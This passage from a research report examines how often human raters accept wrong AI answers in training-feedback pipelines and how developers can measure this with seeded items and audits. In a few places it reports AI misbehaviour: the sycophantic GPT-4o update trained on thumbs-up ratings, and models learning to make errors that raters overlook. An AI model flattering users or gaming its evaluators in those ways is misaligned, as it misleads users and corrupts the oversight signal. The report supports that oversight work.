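4. **Gold labels:** who or what supplied them, and how the rate changes after a recheck.
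5. **Outputs:** how the researchers chose them, what share were wrong, and what evaluators knew about that share.
6. **Evaluators:** who they were, whom the researchers excluded and why, and the full payment scheme.
7. **Conditions:** the time limit, the available tools, and how many evaluators ran out of time.
8. **Uncertainty:** the number of evaluators and of different wrong outputs, and how the margin allows for related judgments.

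The counts fit in two rows of a table, and readers can use them to calculate the rate at any threshold. To recalculate the error margin, they need the individual judgments, with anonymous codes for the evaluator and the output. Steyvers and colleagues have made their behavioural data public.

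## How raters work in production feedback pipelines

The experiments described so far mostly asked people whether an answer was correct. Companies that collect feedback to train or monitor their models often ask something else, such as which of two answers is better or whether the user liked a reply. They also rarely disclose the conditions under which the people who respond (production raters) work.

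*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now often train on synthetic data generated from written specifications as well as on human feedback, but that human feedback still has a central role. This feedback comes in five main forms.

| Form of feedback | What the rater records | Is it a verdict on correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | Which of two answers is better | No |
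| Paid rating against guidelines or a rubric | A score on each criterion | Only if correctness is a criterion |
| Expert review | Scores, corrections or a model answer | Often |
| Vote on a public comparison site | Which of two answers is better, or a tie | No |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked the reply | No |

The most detailed accounts from developers appear to date from 2022 and 2024. Most public information about current practice comes from journalists and from the firms that recruit raters. It covers pay fairly well but includes little about how raters check answers.

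### Paid comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. Crowd workers chatted with the model about any topic. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

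About 80% of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and most of the rest came from Upwork, where hourly pay is easier to arrange. When the researchers first reviewed the Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Each contributed about 4% on average, so one credulous worker could have noticeably influenced the reward model.

Bai and colleagues selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than the quality of their choices. They expected people who wrote well and had interesting conversations to also be better judges. When they later compared the workers' choices with their own, the two agreed only about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, but 63% agreement is little reason to think that good writers are good at spotting errors.

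Bai and colleagues told workers in the instructions that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. They report that workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, which the workers could have discovered with one click. The workers were rewarding replies with a false detail, but this isn't a false acceptance rate, because the paper doesn't count these cases and a reply with a dead link may still have been the better of the two.

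For models released in 2025 or 2026, no developer seems to have published how long raters typically spend on a comparison, how much they are paid, or what share of items they skip.

### Guidelines and rubrics

Raters who score one answer at a time usually work from written guidelines. Some of Google's became public in 2023 through a Bloomberg investigation of the people who rated Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidelines that instructed raters, in some cases, to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and that included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example from the training documents, raters had to assess Bard's advice on the dose of a blood pressure drug.

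OSnews, which quotes the same investigation, reports that deadlines could be as short as three minutes and that raters assessed answers on medication and state law without expertise in those subjects. Readers in the study by Wen and colleagues also had three minutes, but they were given the source passage and had only two options to choose from. A rater who has to find a source first will probably miss more errors in the same time.

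Some newer projects use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one task. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026) describes a project at Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, then wrote an ideal answer to each question and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers did not tell one contractor which company would use the data or how.

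A rater using a rubric can wrongly approve an answer on one criterion and judge it correctly on the others. Even a rater who applies every criterion correctly can miss an error that no criterion covers. A mistake in the rubric may do more damage, because it affects every answer that people or models grade against it.

On another Mercor project described in the same feature, workers scored real conversations between users and a chatbot on criteria that included how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. A rater who gives a wrong answer full marks for tone hasn't falsely accepted it, because the rater never judged whether it was correct. But a developer who combines the scores into one reward may still reward the wrong answer.

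### Expert review

Developers increasingly pay professionals to write and grade answers in their own field. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* reports that technology companies recruited hundreds of humanities academics. Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

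Raters' pay varies widely. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports \$12–25 an hour for simple tasks, \$31 for the average AI trainer and \$75–200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. Mercor compiled these figures and has an interest in showing that experts earn more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an advertised rate of \$400 for attorneys, but this is unlikely to be typical because Mercor's own network for lawyers advertises \$60–150.

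Hourly pay gives raters no direct reward for a correct verdict. A contractor told bianet's *Humans in the machine* that a client had also sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Under that rule, a rater who takes a few more minutes to confirm a suspected error risks losing pay for that task. This is one person's account of one project, and it is unclear how common such rules are.

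Recruiters screen applicants with AI-run interviews. bianet reports that the software assesses the technical depth, pace and enunciation of their answers. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants. A strict interview can select people who know their subject, but it doesn't measure how often they would approve a persuasive wrong answer. Mercor also requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some people doing this.

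McAleese and colleagues give the best published description of how expert raters check answers. They hired programmers from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The programmers could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. Writing a critique took a median of about 50 minutes, but an ordinary rating may take far less time.

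Even with that much time, the programmers missed many of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews than the AI critics did. They also point to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, such as unfamiliar software libraries, and to the difficulty of some bugs.

Experts also see a larger share of wrong answers than ordinary raters do. Dagens PS describes experts who write problems hard enough to make a model fail and then correct its answer. These experts expect errors and often already know the solution, so they should accept fewer wrong answers than they would when rating routine conversations, where most answers are right and someone else wrote the question.

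### Votes and thumbs

Public comparison sites let anyone put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran such a site for models that search the web. Over seven weeks, 11,650 users in 136 countries had about 24,000 conversations. Voting was optional, and users cast about 12,700 votes, or about one for every two conversations.

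These voters have an advantage over paid raters because they wrote the question and know what they wanted from the answer, but nobody checks whether they have expertise or look anything up. To test whether the voters chose at random, the researchers had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. The experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties.

Developers have even less control over ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply. Users get no instructions, pay or deadline, and they can ignore the buttons. Developers can collect these ratings in huge numbers, but they don't seem to publish what share of replies users rate.

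The share of ratings that are positive also can't stand in for the share of users who accepted an answer, because people who notice an error may be more likely to respond than people who don't. Suppose 1,000 users receive a wrong answer and 600 of them believe it. If 2% of the believers press thumbs-up and 10% of the other 400 press thumbs-down, the developer sees 12 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. Only 23% of the ratings are positive, although 60% of the users accepted the answer. If satisfied users were more likely to respond, the ratings would overstate acceptance instead.

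### From verdicts to preferences

Most published false acceptance rates come from verdicts on single answers, while comparisons produce preferences. Signal detection theory offers a way to get from one to the other. Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong one and chooses whichever looks sounder. In the model with two bell curves of equal width, the average impressions of the two answers are d′ apart, and each impression has a standard deviation of 1. If the impressions are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √2. Therefore

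chance of preferring the correct answer = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, which converts a position on the standard bell curve back into a percentage.

If raters approve 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. Dividing by √2 gives 0.60, and Φ(0.60) is about 72%. Raters therefore prefer the wrong answer in about 28% of pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer.

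Raters who must choose between two answers will pick one even if both look doubtful, so their threshold for accepting an answer does not affect the choice. As a result, raters with the same false acceptance rate can produce very different preferences.

| Correct acceptance | False acceptance | d′ | Pairs won by the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.25 | 43% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 28% |
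| 95% | 50% | 1.64 | 12% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 28% |

Raters in the last row accept far fewer wrong answers than those in the second row, but only because they are stricter. Training raters to be this strict would not improve their comparisons.

Wrong answers can win fewer comparisons even when the false acceptance rate is higher. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted slightly more wrong answers with a one-sided explanation than with the answer alone, but d′ was also higher (0.44 compared with 0.16). By the formula, the wrong answer would win 38% of pairs with the explanation and 45% without it. The estimates of d′ are too uncertain to establish that difference, but they illustrate why a developer who collects comparisons also needs to know how often people accept correct answers.

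The formula makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the rater's impressions of the two answers are independent. Both answers address the same question, so a rater who finds the topic confusing may be unsure about both. If the two impressions have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 1, and the rater picks the correct answer in 80% of pairs instead of 72%. A rater who sees two conflicting answers also learns that at least one is wrong and what to check.

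The formula also assumes that raters care only about soundness, but they may prefer longer or friendlier answers. If the wrong answer's style appeals to raters as much as an extra half standard deviation of soundness would, that answer wins about 40% of pairs. The 28% figure is therefore a starting point, and wrong answers could win more or less often in real comparisons.

The effect on training also depends on how the mistakes are distributed. At one extreme, 28% of raters choose the wrong answer in every pair. The majority then prefers the correct answer each time, and a reward model with enough data can learn to score it higher. At the other extreme, all raters choose the wrong answer in the same 28% of pairs and the correct answer in the rest. The reward model will then learn to score some wrong answers above correct ones, and the language model can learn to produce more errors of that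 kind.

The reward model that Bai and colleagues trained sometimes preferred a thorough-sounding but misleading reply to one that admitted ignorance. They tested it on pairs of replies written to assess helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it made this mistake in all three of the cases where it was confidently wrong. Three cases can't show how common the mistake was, or whether the workers' preferences caused it.

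If both answers are wrong, the formula doesn't apply, and a wrong answer wins unless the rater can declare a tie or reject both. The rater may have spotted both errors and chosen the less serious one, so a win doesn't mean the rater believed the answer. That choice can still be useful for training if the preferred answer is closer to the truth. But if the rater noticed neither error, the preference only shows which answer the rater found more convincing.

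If each answer in a pair has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, both are wrong in 9% of pairs and exactly one is wrong in 42%. The wrong answer wins 28% of the pairs with exactly one wrong answer, or 12% of all pairs. Adding the pairs in which both are wrong, a wrong answer wins about 21% of comparisons. In practice, hard questions tend to produce two wrong answers. If the errors always coincided, both answers would be wrong in 30% of pairs, so a wrong answer would win 30% of comparisons.

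Allowing ties helps only if the developer records why the rater chose one, because a plain tie can mean that both answers were good or that both were bad. Ties made up 31% and 45% of two sets of votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected to compare models with and without web search. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference. This removes many near-ties but keeps pairs of wrong answers in which one was much more convincing than the other.

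### Errors in real feedback data

The most direct evidence of accepted errors comes from McAleese and colleagues. They ran an AI critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

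The gap between 24% and 6% exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed wrong critiques. The 6% may be too low, because second raters without help can overlook the same errors as the first.

Both figures are closer to false trust than to false acceptance, because they start from answers that a rater approved. To get the false acceptance rate, we would also need to know how many faulty answers the first raters rejected. Suppose 6% of the answers called flawless were actually faulty, and the raters called 80% of the sound answers flawless. If a fifth of all the answers were faulty, the false acceptance rate would be about 20%. If only a twentieth were faulty, it would be about 97%. The study therefore shows that raters approved serious errors in real training data, but not what share of all the errors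 they approved.

*Search Arena* provides weaker evidence. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to classify the citations in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They estimated how each kind of citation related to users' votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no significant effect.

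In this type of model, a coefficient of 0.27 means each additional unit multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.27, or 1.31. The units are normalised, so one unit isn't one citation. Between two otherwise equal answers, an extra unit of either supporting or irrelevant citations would raise one answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Users apparently rewarded citations whether or not they supported the claim.

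The correlation between irrelevant citations and user votes only suggests false acceptance. A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, and users voted on whole answers, not individual claims. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have won for other reasons, such as covering more of the topic. An experiment that changed only the citations would be a better test.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges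 that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

This episode shows that user approval, in training and in testing, can favour a model that the developer later judges to be worse. It doesn't measure how often users accept wrong answers, because OpenAI does not report comparing users' ratings with whether the replies were correct, and an agreeable reply can be right. OpenAI's account also doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes.

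Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring what users believed. They ran an AI classifier on more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down. The classifier flagged conversations that could give a user false beliefs, and conversations with signs that the user had adopted one because of the AI. Both groups had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall.

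That is evidence from real use that people can approve of a conversation that misled them. But the second group can't provide a false acceptance rate, because the classifier selected it for signs that the user had accepted the false belief, so the denominator omits users who recognized the same claims as false. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked something other than the false claim. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users.

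The same study found that a reward model does not necessarily reproduce the preference for harmful replies found in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that could distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. They sampled up to 32 replies to each prompt and selected the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of selected replies that were harmful, so on these prompts the reward model did not reliably correct users' preference either.

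## Predicting and measuring false acceptance in production

Production feedback rarely comes with gold labels. A developer who wants to know how often raters accept wrong answers can either predict the rate from an experiment or have someone check part of the raters' work.

### When a laboratory rate carries over

A false acceptance rate measured in the laboratory applies to a production pipeline if the production raters see the same mix of errors as the laboratory evaluators did, are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and need the same amount of evidence before they reject an output. If only the mix of errors differs, the developer can correct for it by reweighting the laboratory results to match the production mix.

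Suppose evaluators accept 20% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones. On an even mix, their false acceptance rate is 45%. If four in five production errors are subtle, the predicted rate is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%

To do this, the developer has to know the mix of errors in production, which the errors that raters reject don't accurately represent. If 100 production errors included 20 obvious and 80 subtle ones, raters who performed as they did in the laboratory would reject 16 of the obvious errors and 24 of the subtle ones. A developer who looked only at these 40 would conclude that 60% of errors are subtle, and would predict a false acceptance rate of 50% instead of 60%. The developer has to estimate the mix from a random sample of all outputs, including those that raters accepted.

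Reweighting also assumes that the 20% and 70% stay the same in production. They will change if raters put in less effort. If production raters approve a third of the outputs without checking them and treat the rest as the evaluators did, the rate rises to

1/3 + 2/3 × 60% = 73%

A more lenient threshold can have a similar effect. If raters checked everything but their threshold in the signal detection model were half a standard deviation more lenient, they would accept 37% of the obvious errors and 85% of the subtle ones, or about 75% overall. Neither change would appear in the laboratory data, and the two production rates are too close to show which one had happened. The cause matters because raters who skip checks may need more time or better pay, while lenient raters may need clearer instructions about when to reject.

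A threshold set on test data can fail in production. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that look for missing information in AI-written notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, in which one note had a single known error and the other was clean. When they ran judges on 261 real notes from commercial products, none of the flagging thresholds from the artificial notes worked. After recalibration, the best single-prompt method still found more omissions than the best conventional judge, with half as many false alarms, so some of its advantage in telling flawed notes from clean ones had carried over.

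### Radiologists at work and in tests

The clearest comparisons of people at work and in tests come from breast screening, where missing a cancer corresponds to accepting an error. Researchers can show radiologists the same mammograms in both settings, and biopsies and later check-ups show which ones contained a cancer.

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the mammograms over nine months, so cancers still made up about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. Each case went to a single radiologist. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

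| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |

The clinic miss rate was two and a half times the laboratory rate. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one, so the signs were visible. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the prevalence effect, but the laboratory session also differed from the clinic in other ways, such as the absence of real patients. The d′ values, calculated here from the published rates, suggest that discrimination may also have been worse in the clinic, but the clinic value has a standard error of about 0.27, so the difference in d′ could be due to chance. The clinic miss rate of 30% comes from only 50 verdicts and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

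An earlier study found a difference in the opposite direction. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine radiologists re-read mammograms they had judged in the clinic, mixed with others they hadn't seen. The radiologists did better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that this result arose because the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. They had ten Australian readers each re-read 200 of their own past cases, and tried to keep the available information the same. Agreement between the original and repeated verdicts was 0.72–0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 when readers had the patient's earlier mammograms, as they usually did at work, and 0.69 when they didn't. Agreement was 0.77 for five other readers who judged the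 same cases twice under identical test conditions, so the test came close to reproducing the ten readers' ordinary decisions.

The readers in that study also tended to find more cancers in the test than they had at work, though not significantly more. The choice of cases could explain this by itself. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the reader had missed, which put the clinical detection rate near 50% by design. Misses were so rare that half of the sets included fewer than ten missed cancers. A reader who missed a cancer through a momentary lapse will often catch it the second time, so the detection rate would probably have risen even if test conditions had no effect.

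Where people take a test seems to matter little. Soh and colleagues compared tests in readers' own clinic with tests in a laboratory and found no reliable difference in how closely the readers' confidence ratings matched their original reports. *Radiologist Self-training* likewise found no significant overall difference between radiologists who took test sets at workshops and those who took them at work. Moving an AI evaluation from a university to a company's rating platform is therefore unlikely to make it realistic if evaluators still know it is a test.

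A test can also predict a group's average reasonably well without identifying the weakest individuals. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared 83 radiologists' test results with their records in practice. On test sets with 15 cancers that were hard to find, the correlation between detection rates on the test and in practice was 0.46 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.69). On sets with 30 cancers, it was close to zero. The correlations are weak partly because of noise, since the average radiologist's clinical rate was based on only 26 cancers and had a margin of error of about 13 points. But a company that used such a test to decide which raters to keep would make many mistakes.

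The same study shows how easily a difference in cases can be mistaken for a difference in performance. The radiologists' detection rate averaged 69% in the tests and 87% in practice, but these figures came from different mammograms and used different gold labels. For the test mammograms, Miglioretti and colleagues also compared the test verdicts with the original clinical verdicts, most of which other radiologists had given. With the same gold labels, the detection rates were nearly identical, at 72–83% in the tests and 73–83% in practice.

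Checking AI answers differs from reading mammograms in ways that limit the comparison. Cancers appear in about 0.3% of screening mammograms, but wrong answers are probably much more common in most rating work, so the prevalence effect may be weaker in rating. Raters can also look up a claim or run a program, so their results depend more on time and effort. Radiologists at work have patients to worry about, while raters may be more careful in an experiment that pays a bonus than during a long shift at an hourly rate.

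Another difference is that a model trained on raters' verdicts can learn to make more of the errors they accept, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, whereas cancers don't adapt to what radiologists overlook. A false acceptance rate measured before that training would be too low for the model's later outputs.

Developers can vary working conditions more freely than hospitals can. A company can change the share of wrong outputs in a rating queue, or the time allowed for each output, for a random group of its raters. It could then measure how each change affects people doing their normal job. Evans and colleagues could not raise the share of cancers in the clinic to 50%, because radiologists would have noticed at once.

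### Physicians who check AI drafts

The closest equivalent for AI outputs is a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit every draft before "sending" it.

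According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors in the drafts, a false acceptance rate of 65–75%. The physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

The gap between the two measures is apparently due to the 20–40% of erroneous drafts that people edited but sent with the error still in place. A developer who used edits as feedback and counted every edited draft as a rejection would have estimated false acceptance at 35–45%, far below the actual rate.

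Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The AI judges in their own experiments were much worse at catching omissions than other errors. When eight conventional judges compared a flawed note with its clean version, they scored 0.79–0.94 if the flaw was an added or altered fact and 0.50–0.63 if it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to reweight human error rates with figures from AI judges.

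Four planted errors can't represent everything an AI system gets wrong. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* checked 50 AI-written discharge notes and found one invented statement, about a splint and a dressing that the patient had not received. Five of six physicians removed it. The drafts also had six omissions, but physicians who wrote the notes by hand left out the same information in 58% of cases, so it is debatable whether these were errors.

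Mistakes in dictated text may be easier to spot. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, about one flawed note in eight still had such an error after review. These reviewers did much better than those in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, perhaps because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

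In everyday use, clinicians can also ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed software logs from 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started 58% of them from the draft. They kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in only 227, about a quarter.

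A simulation in which people have to deal with every draft can't predict how many errors reach patients without this information. If clinicians used a fifth of the wrong drafts and missed the error in 70% of those, 14% of the wrong drafts would reach patients with the error. The true figure could be lower if clinicians mostly ignore the drafts that look wrong. Logs alone can't show whether they do, because logs record whether someone used a draft but not whether the draft was right. Unlike the radiology studies, none of these studies compared the same people's verdicts in a test and at work.

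### Seeded items

A developer can measure false acceptance directly by placing seeded items, which are outputs with known verdicts, unannounced among the raters' ordinary work. Evans and colleagues obtained their clinic figures this way, and they suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine quality checks.

Airports already do something similar with threat image projection software, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that the threat was a test. This keeps screeners in practice with objects they almost never see, but it also lets them learn what the test images look like. Feedback can also change how people judge other items, as it did on the labelling platform that Epping and colleagues studied. A company that wants to measure its raters without influencing them should not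 reveal which items were seeded, at least until the measurement is over.

The number of seeded items needed depends on whether the developer wants a rate for the whole group or for each rater. At a false acceptance rate near 50%, 25 verdicts on wrong items give a margin of about 20 points, 100 give 10 and 400 give 5. Suppose each rater judges 50 outputs a day, one of which is a wrong seeded item. Measuring one rater to within 10 points would take 100 working days, by which time the rater may have improved and the developer may have replaced the model. Twenty raters would supply 100 verdicts in five days, but the margin would be somewhat wider because verdicts by the same person are correlated.

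Adding more seeded items is faster but changes the share of wrong outputs, which can itself affect the raters' threshold. If 5% of ordinary outputs are wrong and wrong seeded items make up 2% of the queue, the total share of wrong outputs is

0.98 × 5% + 2% = 6.9%

If 5% of answers are wrong before seeding and seeded wrong answers make up 10% of the queue, the share of wrong answers rises to 14.5%. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, which they considered too small a change to affect the radiologists. Those percentages imply roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms, so about one case in 70 was a test. The developer also needs to seed some correct answers to measure how often people accept them.

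Seeded items have to look like ordinary items. Evans and colleagues gave each case a fictitious name and number and a suitable medical history, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. Seeded AI outputs should come from the same model version as the ordinary ones and match them in topic, length and formatting. They should appear at irregular intervals, and no rater should see the same one twice. The developer can compare how long raters spend on seeded and ordinary items of similar length, since a clear difference would suggest that raters can spot the seeded ones.

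Hospitals and AI companies both have to keep the tests from causing harm. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and the researchers kept the inserted cases out of official records. A company can tell raters that some items are tests without saying which. It should also leave the wrong answers it planted out of the training data, or the model may learn from the raters' mistakes on them.

Even well-hidden seeded items can only contain errors that somebody has already found, like the natural bugs that McAleese and colleagues collected, so the measured rate may be too low. The set also goes out of date when a new model makes different errors. Seeding is harder to justify with chatbot users than with paid raters, because a company would have to give wrong answers on purpose to people who may rely on them.

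### Audits of accepted and rejected outputs

In an audit, the raters do their normal work, and the developer then has specialists label random samples of the outputs the raters accepted and rejected. This covers the model's natural errors in their natural proportions.

Suppose raters accepted 10,000 outputs and rejected 1,000, and the audit finds that 8% of the accepted sample and 60% of the rejected sample were wrong.

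| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong in the sample | 8% | 60% |
| Estimated wrong outputs | 800 | 600 |

The estimated false acceptance rate is 800 / (800 + 600), meaning the raters accepted about 57% of wrong answers. By the same figures, they accepted 9,200 of 9,600 correct answers, or about 96%.

An audit of only the accepted outputs would measure false trust, which is the 8%. Without a sample of the rejected outputs, the developer can only set a lower limit on false acceptance. The rate would be 44% (800 / 1,800) if all 1,000 rejected outputs were wrong, and 100% if none were. If a pipeline deletes rejected outputs, the developer cannot calculate the rate later.

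The accepted outputs need the larger sample, because a small change in their error rate affects many outputs. If specialists label 400 accepted and 100 rejected outputs, which is close to the best split for these numbers, the margin on the 57% is about 9 points. With 250 of each, it is about 11 points.

The audit's 400 and 100 labels can also test a laboratory prediction. The result, a range of about 48% to 66%, would fit the earlier prediction of 60% but not the 73% and 75% expected from skipped checks or a more lenient threshold. The specialists can also sort the errors they find by type, which gives the mix of error types in production for reweighting future experiments.

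As with gold labels, mistakes that auditors share with the raters lower the measured rate. If auditors missed a quarter of the accepted errors, they would find 6% of accepted outputs wrong instead of 8%, and the estimated rate would fall from 57% to 50%.

What auditors know about a case can also bias them. In breast screening, reviewers re-examine earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that up to half of these cancers show some sign on the earlier images, from minor changes that look harmless to obvious misses. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share missed range from 10% to 35% and depend on whether reviewers know about the later diagnosis. This is another reason for auditors of AI outputs to work blind, including to user complaints.

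For comparison data, the specialists have to label both answers. If a sample of 1,000 pairs includes 200 with exactly one wrong answer, and raters preferred the wrong one in 56 of these, the error rate is 28%. Pairs with two wrong answers belong in a separate count.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are harder to audit. Specialists can label a random sample of all the answers, but they can't tell what users who left no rating believed. The developer could ask a random sample of users whether they think the answer they received was correct. If most replied, the developer could combine their responses with the specialists' labels to calculate a false acceptance rate for users as well.
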